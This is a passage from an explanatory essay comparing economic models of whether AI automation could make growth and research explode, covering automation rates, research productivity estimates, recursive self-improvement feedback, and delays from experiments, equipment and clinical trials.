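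Jones and Tonetti set r at a third, p at 0.5 and k at about 0.36. The strength is then 0.95 with m at 4.13, the value for private business, and 2.06 with m at 9.96, the value for computers. Growth explodes if the strength is above 1. The slow forecast, at 0.95, is just below that, and increasing r from 0.33 to about 0.35 would raise it above 1. Even at 0.95, growth doesn't stay near 2% for good. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that incomes are only 13% above trend after 40 years.

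The slow forecast for this century is much more robust than the claim that growth won't eventually explode. Suppose r were 0.6, the higher value that Trammell and Korinek discuss. The strength would then be about 1.7, well above the threshold. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

years = 1 / ((strength − 1) × starting growth rate)

Starting from growth of 2% a year, that comes to 70 years. The formula also underestimates the time, since it gives 23 years for the computer case and the full simulation gives about 40.

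### Testing the numbers behind the forecasts

The forecasts depend on how easily tasks replace one another and how quickly machines take them over. Jones and Tonetti didn't test how their forecasts respond to other values of σ, although they did so for their historical results. They do give an approximation that makes a rough test possible:

strength ≈ (p* + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here p* is the rate at which people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. The table shows the result for several values of σ and x. A result above 1 means that growth eventually explodes.

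| Tasks taken over each year (x) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the estimate for private business) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% (computers) | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

The speed of automation matters more than σ over this range. With automation at 4% a year, growth explodes in every column, and at 0.85% it explodes in none. Whether growth explodes depends on σ only in the middle row.

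The evidence for a σ of 0.3 comes mostly from studies of capital and labour, and Jones has since moved to a lower value. Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of his essay, cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, and AI that replaces all of it raises GDP by 19%. By the formula for infinitely productive machines, that gain implies a σ of about 0.2, while a σ of 0.3 would give a gain of 35%.

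The estimate of x is weaker. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a chatbot tool that searches sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, then estimated how much of each task machines did at various dates. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates, counting all tasks equally. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

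The results are very sensitive to the rate at which machines took over tasks. If that rate were half what the chatbot reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. There would then be almost no support for the claim that machines have improved much faster than people in private business.

A list of tasks that already existed in 1950 may also make automation look faster than it was, because it leaves out work that people have taken up since, such as maintaining websites. If such work is common, the true x is lower, and the first forecast could be too high. With x at 0.85% and σ at 0.3, long-run growth in income per person would be about 1.3% a year, less than today. Better data therefore might not strengthen the case for explosive growth.

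### Whether AI breaks with the past

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti. Coey's main complaint is that the historical rate of automation is a poor guide to the future if AI differs from earlier machines. Coey considers the model a reasonable account of past automation but finds nothing in it specific to AI, and suggests several changes.

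One objection is that researchers can aim at bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage, but real firms have strong reasons to work on whatever holds them back. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns. This objection has some force, but the incentive isn't new. Hospitals, schools and builders have spent heavily on labour for decades, so inventors have long had good reason to automate nursing, teaching and bricklaying. AI would have to make those efforts more successful.

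Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so unlike Davidson and colleagues' model, it can't represent AI research that improves AI faster than everything else. Coey adds that AI might raise the returns to research by helping scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments. That alone would probably not bring an explosion in the next few decades, as the calculation with an r of 0.6 showed.

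Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, alongside machines and people. Their number would grow with investment in AI, which could make up for slow-growing human labour. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already fully replace people at any task the machines can do. Digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or could do them sooner. This suggestion is therefore equivalent to assuming a higher x. His last suggestion, that people and machines often do a task together, is different because better AI could then speed up slow tasks before it could take them over.

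Jones and Tonetti's March version came out 18 days after Coey's post and doesn't mention him. Its computer case describes AI as a break with the past, which partly answers his complaint that they only extend old trends. It doesn't answer his points about bottlenecks and AI research, because it keeps the single stock of ideas.

Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author heard Jones speak, argues that growth will be faster than even the computer case predicts. The author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's later figures, and attributes almost all of the disagreement to robots. If general-purpose robots can do physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, people will no longer be the weak links, and σ between human and machine tasks will hardly matter. Other limits, such as energy, would constrain growth instead.

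The post gives two reasons to distrust the historical trend. AI systems began applying what they learn in one task to others only about a decade ago, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before this could have had much effect. The post also cites measurements by METR, a research organisation, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and claims the pattern will extend to physical work.

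That last step is the weak one, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, where an AI system can easily try again and often check its own result. A robot that drops a patient can't try again. The author answers that robots' software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. But ordinary engineering can take a long time too. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous robot-car race in 2005. He also recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

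Both examples show that AI can do the best-known part of a job long before it can do the rest. They don't refute Bayesian Investor's forecast, which is about broader AI. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and looking after a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of those jobs that growth requires, so one of these forecasts will prove badly wrong fairly soon.

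### How fast automation would have to be

The 13% threshold for explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' model assumes a σ of 1. If σ were 0.3, automating 13% of human tasks once, with no further automation, would raise output by about 22%, even if machines did those tasks in unlimited amounts and the freed workers moved to other tasks immediately. The remaining tasks would then hold growth back again.

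But growth can still explode, as Davidson and colleagues show, if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a sense of how fast that is. Once machines are so plentiful that only the tasks left to people limit output, and if people are about equally good at all of those tasks,

growth of output per person = p* + x/(1 − σ)

The second term is the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3 and p* at 0.5%, the formula gives these rates:

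| Tasks taken over each year (x) | Time for the remaining human tasks to halve | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.9% a year |
| 4% | 17 years | 6.2% a year |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% a year |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% a year |

Growth is steady in each row because x is constant. Growth explodes only if x keeps rising. If each halving of the remaining tasks takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many halvings fit into a finite period, as they did for Good's self-improving machine. In Jones and Tonetti's computer case, the loop raises x in this way until no human tasks remain.

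The two groups of economists therefore agree that scarce tasks limit growth only while they remain scarce, and that automation can end that scarcity. They disagree about how quickly x will rise and whether some tasks will always stay with people.

Reasonable guesses about x can differ widely, as the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show. Converted to the same measure, AI takes over about 0.8% of the remaining human work a year in the modest scenario, 3% in the substantial one and 10% in the extreme one. The comparison is rough because the scenarios weight tasks by pay and include some work that a person does together with AI. Automation in the extreme scenario is more than twice as fast as in the computer industry, which Jones and Tonetti regard as an extreme case.

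The best way to decide between the slow forecast and an explosion would be to measure x for the whole economy every year, using a more reliable method than asking a chatbot about history. If x stayed near 2%, that would support Jones and Tonetti's first forecast, and if it passed 4% and kept rising, that would support Davidson and colleagues.

A few years of fast automation wouldn't be enough, though. AI could take over 10% of human work a year for several years by automating the tasks people do at computers, then slow down sharply when mostly nursing, building and childcare were left. GDP could jump in the meantime, as it does in the extreme scenario, but the jump wouldn't show what would happen next. The best evidence would come after AI had taken over most computer work, when x would either stay high as robots moved into physical jobs or fall back towards its old rate.

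An earlier sign could come from the share of national income that goes to the owners of AI systems and the computers that run them. If tasks left to people still limit output, this share should rise for a while and then shrink as AI gets cheaper, like the share going to computers after the dot-com boom. If it kept growing while the price of AI fell, that would suggest AI was taking over new tasks faster than its old ones were losing value.

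## Whether research effort can outrun the growing difficulty of ideas

AI that did every research task could multiply research effort many times, but each advance would also make the next one harder. Progress keeps speeding up only if effort grows faster than difficulty. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go from human ability to far beyond it, automation may raise output in all fields by far more than growing difficulty lowers it. But it is unclear whether AI research is already slowing down or will first speed up dramatically.

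### Dividing progress by effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as progress divided by the research effort behind it. For the US economy, they measured progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade since the 1930s. To measure effort, they took spending on research and other intellectual property, including software and films, and divided it by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

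They did the same for narrower fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year. They measured progress in crops by yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and in medicine by the years of life saved from diseases such as cancer. Research productivity fell by around 5% a year in both fields.

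Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, not only within individual fields. Researchers have kept opening new fields, moving from steam to electricity to chips, but productivity would have held steady if these had fully made up for the growing difficulty of progress in the old ones.

The difficulty parameter β follows from these rates. If the parallelisation parameter λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls by β percent whenever technology rises by 1%. That gives

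β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

For chips, where the number of transistors grew by 35% a year, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the economy, the published β of 3.1 corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.6% a year (5.1/3.1).

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β is far lower for chips because they improved so much more over the same period. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip raises the research effort needed for the next 1% of progress by about 15%, while doubling TFP multiplies it by 8.6. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

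### What counts as one idea

These results depend on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises technology by a fixed percentage, and they concede that they do so only for convenience. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if one idea in chip-making is instead defined as whatever adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, rather than falling 18-fold.

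The definition also changes between fields. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line, but they measure crop yields by percentage growth, even though those have risen in straight lines too. Guzey and colleagues try a third definition for medicine, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, and find that research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had already become 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again took 25 times as many researchers.

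The critics' objections hold against the everyday claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They apply less to β, which describes how much effort the next 1% of progress takes, however people define an idea. But β depends on how people choose to measure progress. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, useful progress would have been 17.5% a year and β would be 0.4. Part of the gap between a β of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy therefore comes from the choice of units.

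Falling research productivity may have causes besides ideas getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that uses more fuel without accelerating any faster, which could be due to diminishing returns or a fault in the car. If the fault in research were, for example, growing paperwork, AI researchers might avoid much of it, and a β of 3.1 would be too high for them.

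### A thousand copies or a thousand times the speed

We can't tell from past growth whether λ is 1, because steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β. When effort rises 23-fold and progress doesn't speed up, ideas may have become harder to find, or the extra researchers may have got in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore pair their lower λ with a lower β in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The distinction matters a great deal for a one-year burst of effort, though hardly at all for slow changes.

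A thousand copies of an AI researcher that start work at the same time will try many of the same things, and a copy that needs another's result has to wait for it. A single team that thinks a thousand times faster avoids both problems because it finishes each step before starting the next. A thousand copies multiply the initial growth rate by 1,000^λ, while a thousandfold speedup multiplies it by 1,000 whatever λ is. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.55, which keeps the returns to research at 0.32, a year with a thousand times the researchers brings 26 years of progress. A year at a thousand times the speed brings 181 years of progress if the team's experiments speed up as well.

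The table gives the years of progress from one year at 1,000 times the effort, starting from growth of 1% a year.

| | β = 3.1 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 112 | 240 | 549 |
| λ = 0.75 | 60 | 102 | 152 |
| λ = 0.5 | 22 | 27 | 31 |

The result depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder in the top row, but hardly at all in the bottom row. There, duplication limits the initial speed-up to about 32 times, so the year would bring only about 32 years of progress even if ideas never got harder.

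### Why software is a special case

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while a better cancer drug doesn't add cancer researchers. So if AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of the software's efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. That growth rate rises only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. A slightly higher r can therefore turn a slowdown into an acceleration in software, whereas in medicine or energy it only slightly increases the gain from extra effort.

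Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for computer chess in 2024. Ho and Parker Whitfill followed with estimates for computer vision and language models, and Davidson and Houlden made another for computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a new one. The last column of the table assumes that λ is 1 and gives the time for ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, as a multiple of the time for the first doubling.

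| Estimate | r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |
| Tadepalli, AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. The central estimates also differ more in practice than they seem to. At 1.07, each doubling takes 4% less time than the one before, which few people would call an explosion. At 1.89, each doubling takes 28% less time than the one before.

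In these estimates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli calculates an r of 1.07 from software efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff growing about 2.4-fold. The staff numbers are fairly well known, but published estimates of efficiency growth differ by up to a factor of ten.

### How many researchers a project can use

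Testing whether r is above 1 assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. (MacAskill and Moorhouse credit him with the idea behind their equation in which researchers run out of work that many can do at once.) For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the project could use more engineers. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

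Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing up their work. As a made-up example, suppose a company's chips can run ten million AI researchers, but its tools can give useful work to only one million. The other nine million add nothing until the tools improve.

AI research has this kind of limit for two reasons. Some steps in an experiment must follow one another, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together.

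The conventional test for an intelligence explosion relies on history. If software efficiency has grown faster than the research effort behind it, r is above 1 and automated research should accelerate. In Trammell's model, a failed test still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a passed test no longer guarantees one. The result also depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

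- If it keeps up with the growth of research effort, the conventional result stands.
- If it falls behind research effort but still improves faster than technology as a whole, growth explodes more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks past data are little help here, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. AI should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a project can use. But today's copies think too much alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one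 Bohr.

The argument is convincing, but nobody knows where the limit is. If it is far above the number of researchers that companies could run, it makes no practical difference. Trammell proposes testing when extra AI agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as finding cheaper ways to train a small language model, and the same amount of time.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth is also limited by the time each round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. If this never fell below three months, for example, AI's abilities could grow extremely fast but could not become infinite in a finite time. That rules out the singularity in the growth models, but research could still become about a thousand times as productive within a year if each of four rounds made it 5.6 times as productive.

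### More AI researchers and better ones

In the equation for software, A determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. The equation therefore describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. His view is reasonable once AI can do everything a researcher does. Until then, Tadepalli argues, greater numbers alone can't sustain an acceleration.

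The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back, as nursing did in the economy of bakers and nurses. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

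In Tadepalli's model, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can multiply research effort by at most

(1/(1 − c))^(1/(1 − σ))

where c is the share of research work that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Solving this for c shows how much of the work AI must be able to do before a given multiple is possible at all.

| Elasticity between research tasks (σ) | Effort × 10 | Effort × 100 | Effort × 1,000 |
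|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's main value) | 59% | 83% | 93% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value for the economy) | 80% | 96% | 99% |

A thousandfold rise in research effort therefore requires AI that can do nearly all the work of research, however cheap its copies are.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, the returns to both efficiency and capability must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07 and 3.45, respectively. In a simulation with 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, both are above 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects only the spread of the published evidence. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws, which suggests that the bottleneck would be the number of AI researchers rather than their quality.

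That ranking is open to doubt. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes skilled people. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the human times for 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. At that pace, AI would take over 92% of the remaining work each year, leaving researchers almost nothing to do after two years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which covers the whole economy, the figure is about 10% a year. Real research probably contains more long projects than a set of test tasks does. If so, the true figure for research is below 92%, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

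### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the loop from what AI companies have reported so far. Their simplest model has only people improving algorithms. They then let AI help, and add possible shortages of people, data and computing power. In the version they put numbers to, progress sustains itself without any growth in people or computing power if

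r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They estimate that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. A 15% rise in research effort therefore eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. So if a one-point gain on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain is enough to produce the next one.

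Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, so the true effect is probably smaller. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

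At 9% a point, the loop's strength is about 0.56. That is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it would still multiply the eventual effect of any other improvement by about 2.3 (1/(1 − 0.56)).

The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would already have reached the threshold over those nine points.

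The conclusion is just as sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, below the 9%. At 1.5-fold, r is about 0.37 and the threshold rises to roughly 40%.

Even a loop that passed the threshold could stall. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that stall in this way, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. They also think the loop could make AI much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such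 as mathematics and coding, while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call these numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about how much faster algorithms improve as AI becomes more capable. AI companies have much of the missing evidence, and could publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

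## How far experiments, equipment and waiting limit faster research

AI companies pay for computing power as well as researchers, and drug companies also pay for laboratories, animals and trials on patients. AI can take over some of this work but not all of it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how far the rest would hold research back. (He wrote the 2019 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones.)

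His model treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. The effect of AI depends on what share of the tasks it does, how well and cheaply it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research as a whole. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, measures this last factor. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress.

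### Better machines or more tasks

In this model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. Labour takes about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Benjamin Jones mostly uses a machine share of one third. With that share, progress gets about 0.33% faster if machines get 1% better. He acknowledges that AI's effect may be smaller, because that third also pays for buildings and materials.

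Larger improvements bring less than proportional gains, because a laboratory spends a shrinking share of its budget on whatever has become cheap. If machines become m times as good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s + s × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

where s is the machines' share of spending. With s at a third and σ at 0.5, machines that are ten times as good make progress 1.7 times as fast. Infinitely good machines make it only 2.25 times as fast. In that case the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other tasks, which is 1.5 times as much as before, and the unlimited supply of machine work multiplies progress by another 1.5.

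The table gives Benjamin Jones's main examples. They all assume a σ of 0.5, and the last three also assume that machines already do half of all research tasks.

| What changes | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at everything they already do | × 2.25 |
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of the machine tasks, and other equipment stays the same | × 1.44 |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | × 2.25 |
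| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | × 4 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | × 225 |

A large speed-up therefore depends more on AI taking over more tasks than on AI getting better at a few. By his calculation, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks people do now. If they take over 60%, they must also become about 100 times as good, and if they take over 80%, about ten times as good.

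The speed-up of 225 is misleading for most sciences, because it assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and buildings become infinitely productive along with AI. If half of machine spending instead goes on equipment that AI doesn't improve, as in the 1.44 case, the same equation gives a speed-up of 18. Even if AI did every human task perfectly and for nothing, the speed-up would be only 36.

Small speed-ups can still matter a great deal if they last. Benjamin Jones points out that after 150 years, growth of 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as rich, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%. But he expects the long-run effect of AI on growth to be smaller than the initial one, because ideas get harder to find.

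### How much of research AI would have to do

Suppose people do all the research at first, and AI then takes over a share c of the tasks at no cost. Benjamin Jones's equation then reduces to the same formula as the upper limit in Tadepalli's model of AI research:

speed-up = (1/(1 − c))^(1/(1 − σ))

If no task can replace another (σ = 0), AI that does 90% of tasks makes progress ten times as fast, because the budget pays for ten times as many people on each remaining task. If σ is 0.5, the abundance of AI work also partly makes up for the shortage of human work on the remaining tasks, so the gain is larger.

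The table solves the formula for c. These figures are arithmetic from the equation and don't appear in the paper.

| Share of tasks AI must do at no cost | Progress × 10 | Progress × 100 | Progress × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, researchers move to the remaining tasks | 68% | 90% | 97% |
| σ = 0.5, researchers can't move | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| σ = 0, researchers move to the remaining tasks | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

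The rows in which researchers move between tasks assume that they can do so freely and are just as good at the new ones, as if a theorist could run an animal laboratory the next day. If σ is 0 and nobody can move, AI gives no speed-up until it does every task. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) said that perfecting half of all research tasks would only double progress. The formula in his paper gives a fourfold gain for the same case, because there the budget moves to the other half of the tasks.

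The shares in the table can also stand for shares of spending, which makes them easier to compare with real research. If AI did all the work of researchers for free, it would remove about two thirds of today's costs. If equipment were no better or cheaper than now, the same budget would then bring nine times the progress at a σ of 0.5 and three times at a σ of 0. A hundredfold speed-up would also require much better or cheaper equipment.

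*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a more hopeful version. One form of MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation sets labour's share of research at 70% and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and other inputs at 1. A thousandfold rise in research labour with the same equipment would then multiply research effort by 126 (1,000^0.7), before any loss from duplicated work. With a σ of 0.5, no rise in labour alone could multiply effort by more than 3.3. Both versions use nearly the same labour share, so almost all the difference comes from σ.

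Benjamin Jones takes his σ of 0.5 from a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared teams with different members in hundreds of fields of science and technology. σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical field. This is evidence that a strong colleague can't fully make up for a weak one. It is much weaker evidence on whether plenty of good ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments, because the study looked at differences in teams' members, not in their equipment.

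His other argument is that tools such as statistical software and AlphaFold already do one research task almost perfectly, yet their fields as a whole have sped up far less. These cases support a low σ, but they aren't evidence against a large speedup from AI that can do most tasks. In his talk, Benjamin Jones expected the largest gains in fields where all the work happens on a computer, such as algorithm design.

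A task also counts as done only if the AI does it reliably. Getting 98% of it right may not be enough, since a rocket with 2% of its parts missing may not fly. Someone has to find the errors, and if only people can do that, checking becomes one of the tasks left for them.

### Delays that money can't remove

Benjamin Jones's laboratory can always buy more of whatever is scarce, but it can't make a mouse age faster. When steps have to follow one another, the ones that can't be sped up limit the whole project. If they take up half of its time, the project will still take at least half its usual time, however fast the other steps become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

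In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and people reply when they do, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
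- People set limits, through laws on clinical trials, for example, or by refusing to change their habits.
- Physical laws don't bend. Nothing travels faster than light, and computing needs a minimum amount of energy.

Biologists wait days or weeks for cells to grow, and some studies of people last decades. Research on ageing is the hardest to speed up. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug lengthens their lives takes about that long. The same test in people who start taking the drug at 60 could take 30 years.

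Researchers could avoid much of that wait if they had a measure, such as a blood test, that reliably showed how fast somebody was ageing. Amodei thinks this may be the field's most important need. The measure would have to stay accurate even when drug developers were trying to improve the result, since a drug might change the result without slowing ageing. He thinks AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but admits that people might not yet know that it had worked.

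Clinical trials need long follow-up for a similar reason, since a doctor can't learn in less than five years how many patients survive for five years. Trials also have to be large when a drug works only slightly. The number of patients needed varies with the inverse square of the effect, so a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs with such small effects.

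Instruments take time to build, too. The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and it produced its first collisions in November 2009. Better designs and faster builders could have shortened those 15 years. But physicists who thought a thousand times faster would still have had to wait for people to do the digging and to make and install the parts.

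### One drug from target to approval

A drug's target is usually a protein in the body that plays a part in the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test its safety in animals. Three rounds of human trials follow. The first tests mainly for safety, the second for signs of benefit, and the third for benefit in a large group.

The table follows an imaginary drug through these stages. The usual times are round figures typical of the industry. The last column is a guess at how much of that time would remain if the researchers' thinking, planning and writing were instant.

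| Stage | Usual time | Time without the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | 1 year |
| First human trial | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Second human trial | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Third human trial | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Application and regulator's review | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Total | 13.5 years | 8.5 years |

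Infinitely fast thinking would make this drug arrive only 1.6 times as fast. Even if the regulator's review also took no time, the drug would still take 7.5 years. The guesses would have to be badly wrong for a tenfold speedup to be possible, because human trials alone take 6.5 of the 13.5 years.

But this calculation assumes that AI researchers would choose the same drug as people. About nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Choosing better drugs could reduce those failures, and a better drug could also pass through the trials faster. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that worked extremely well, took about three years to go from its first patient in June 1998 to US approval in May 2001, compared with eight years for the last four stages in the table.

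Suppose a disease needs three attempts, each based on the results of the last and running for the full 13.5 years. A cure would take about 40 years. If AI found the right drug at the first attempt, the cure would take 8.5 years, so progress would be almost five times as fast. If AI still needed three attempts but each took only a year, the cure would take three years, and progress would be about 13 times as fast.

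Amodei estimates one year per drug for drugs that work very well. He thinks biologists would still need a few tries, but that AI could run many projects side by side, enough to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. The arithmetic above supports this only if most new drugs work as well as imatinib did, and nobody knows whether diseases such as Alzheimer's have treatments that effective.

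For the same reason, he doubts that biology could go a hundred times as fast from the start. To get 100 years of progress in one year, AI would need nearly everything to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. A cure that took three attempts, each with a one-year trial, couldn't fit into that year.

### Whether AI research needs more computing power

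AI research doesn't need experiments on patients or mice, so it may have fewer delays. But researchers test most ideas by training a model, which takes computing power and time.

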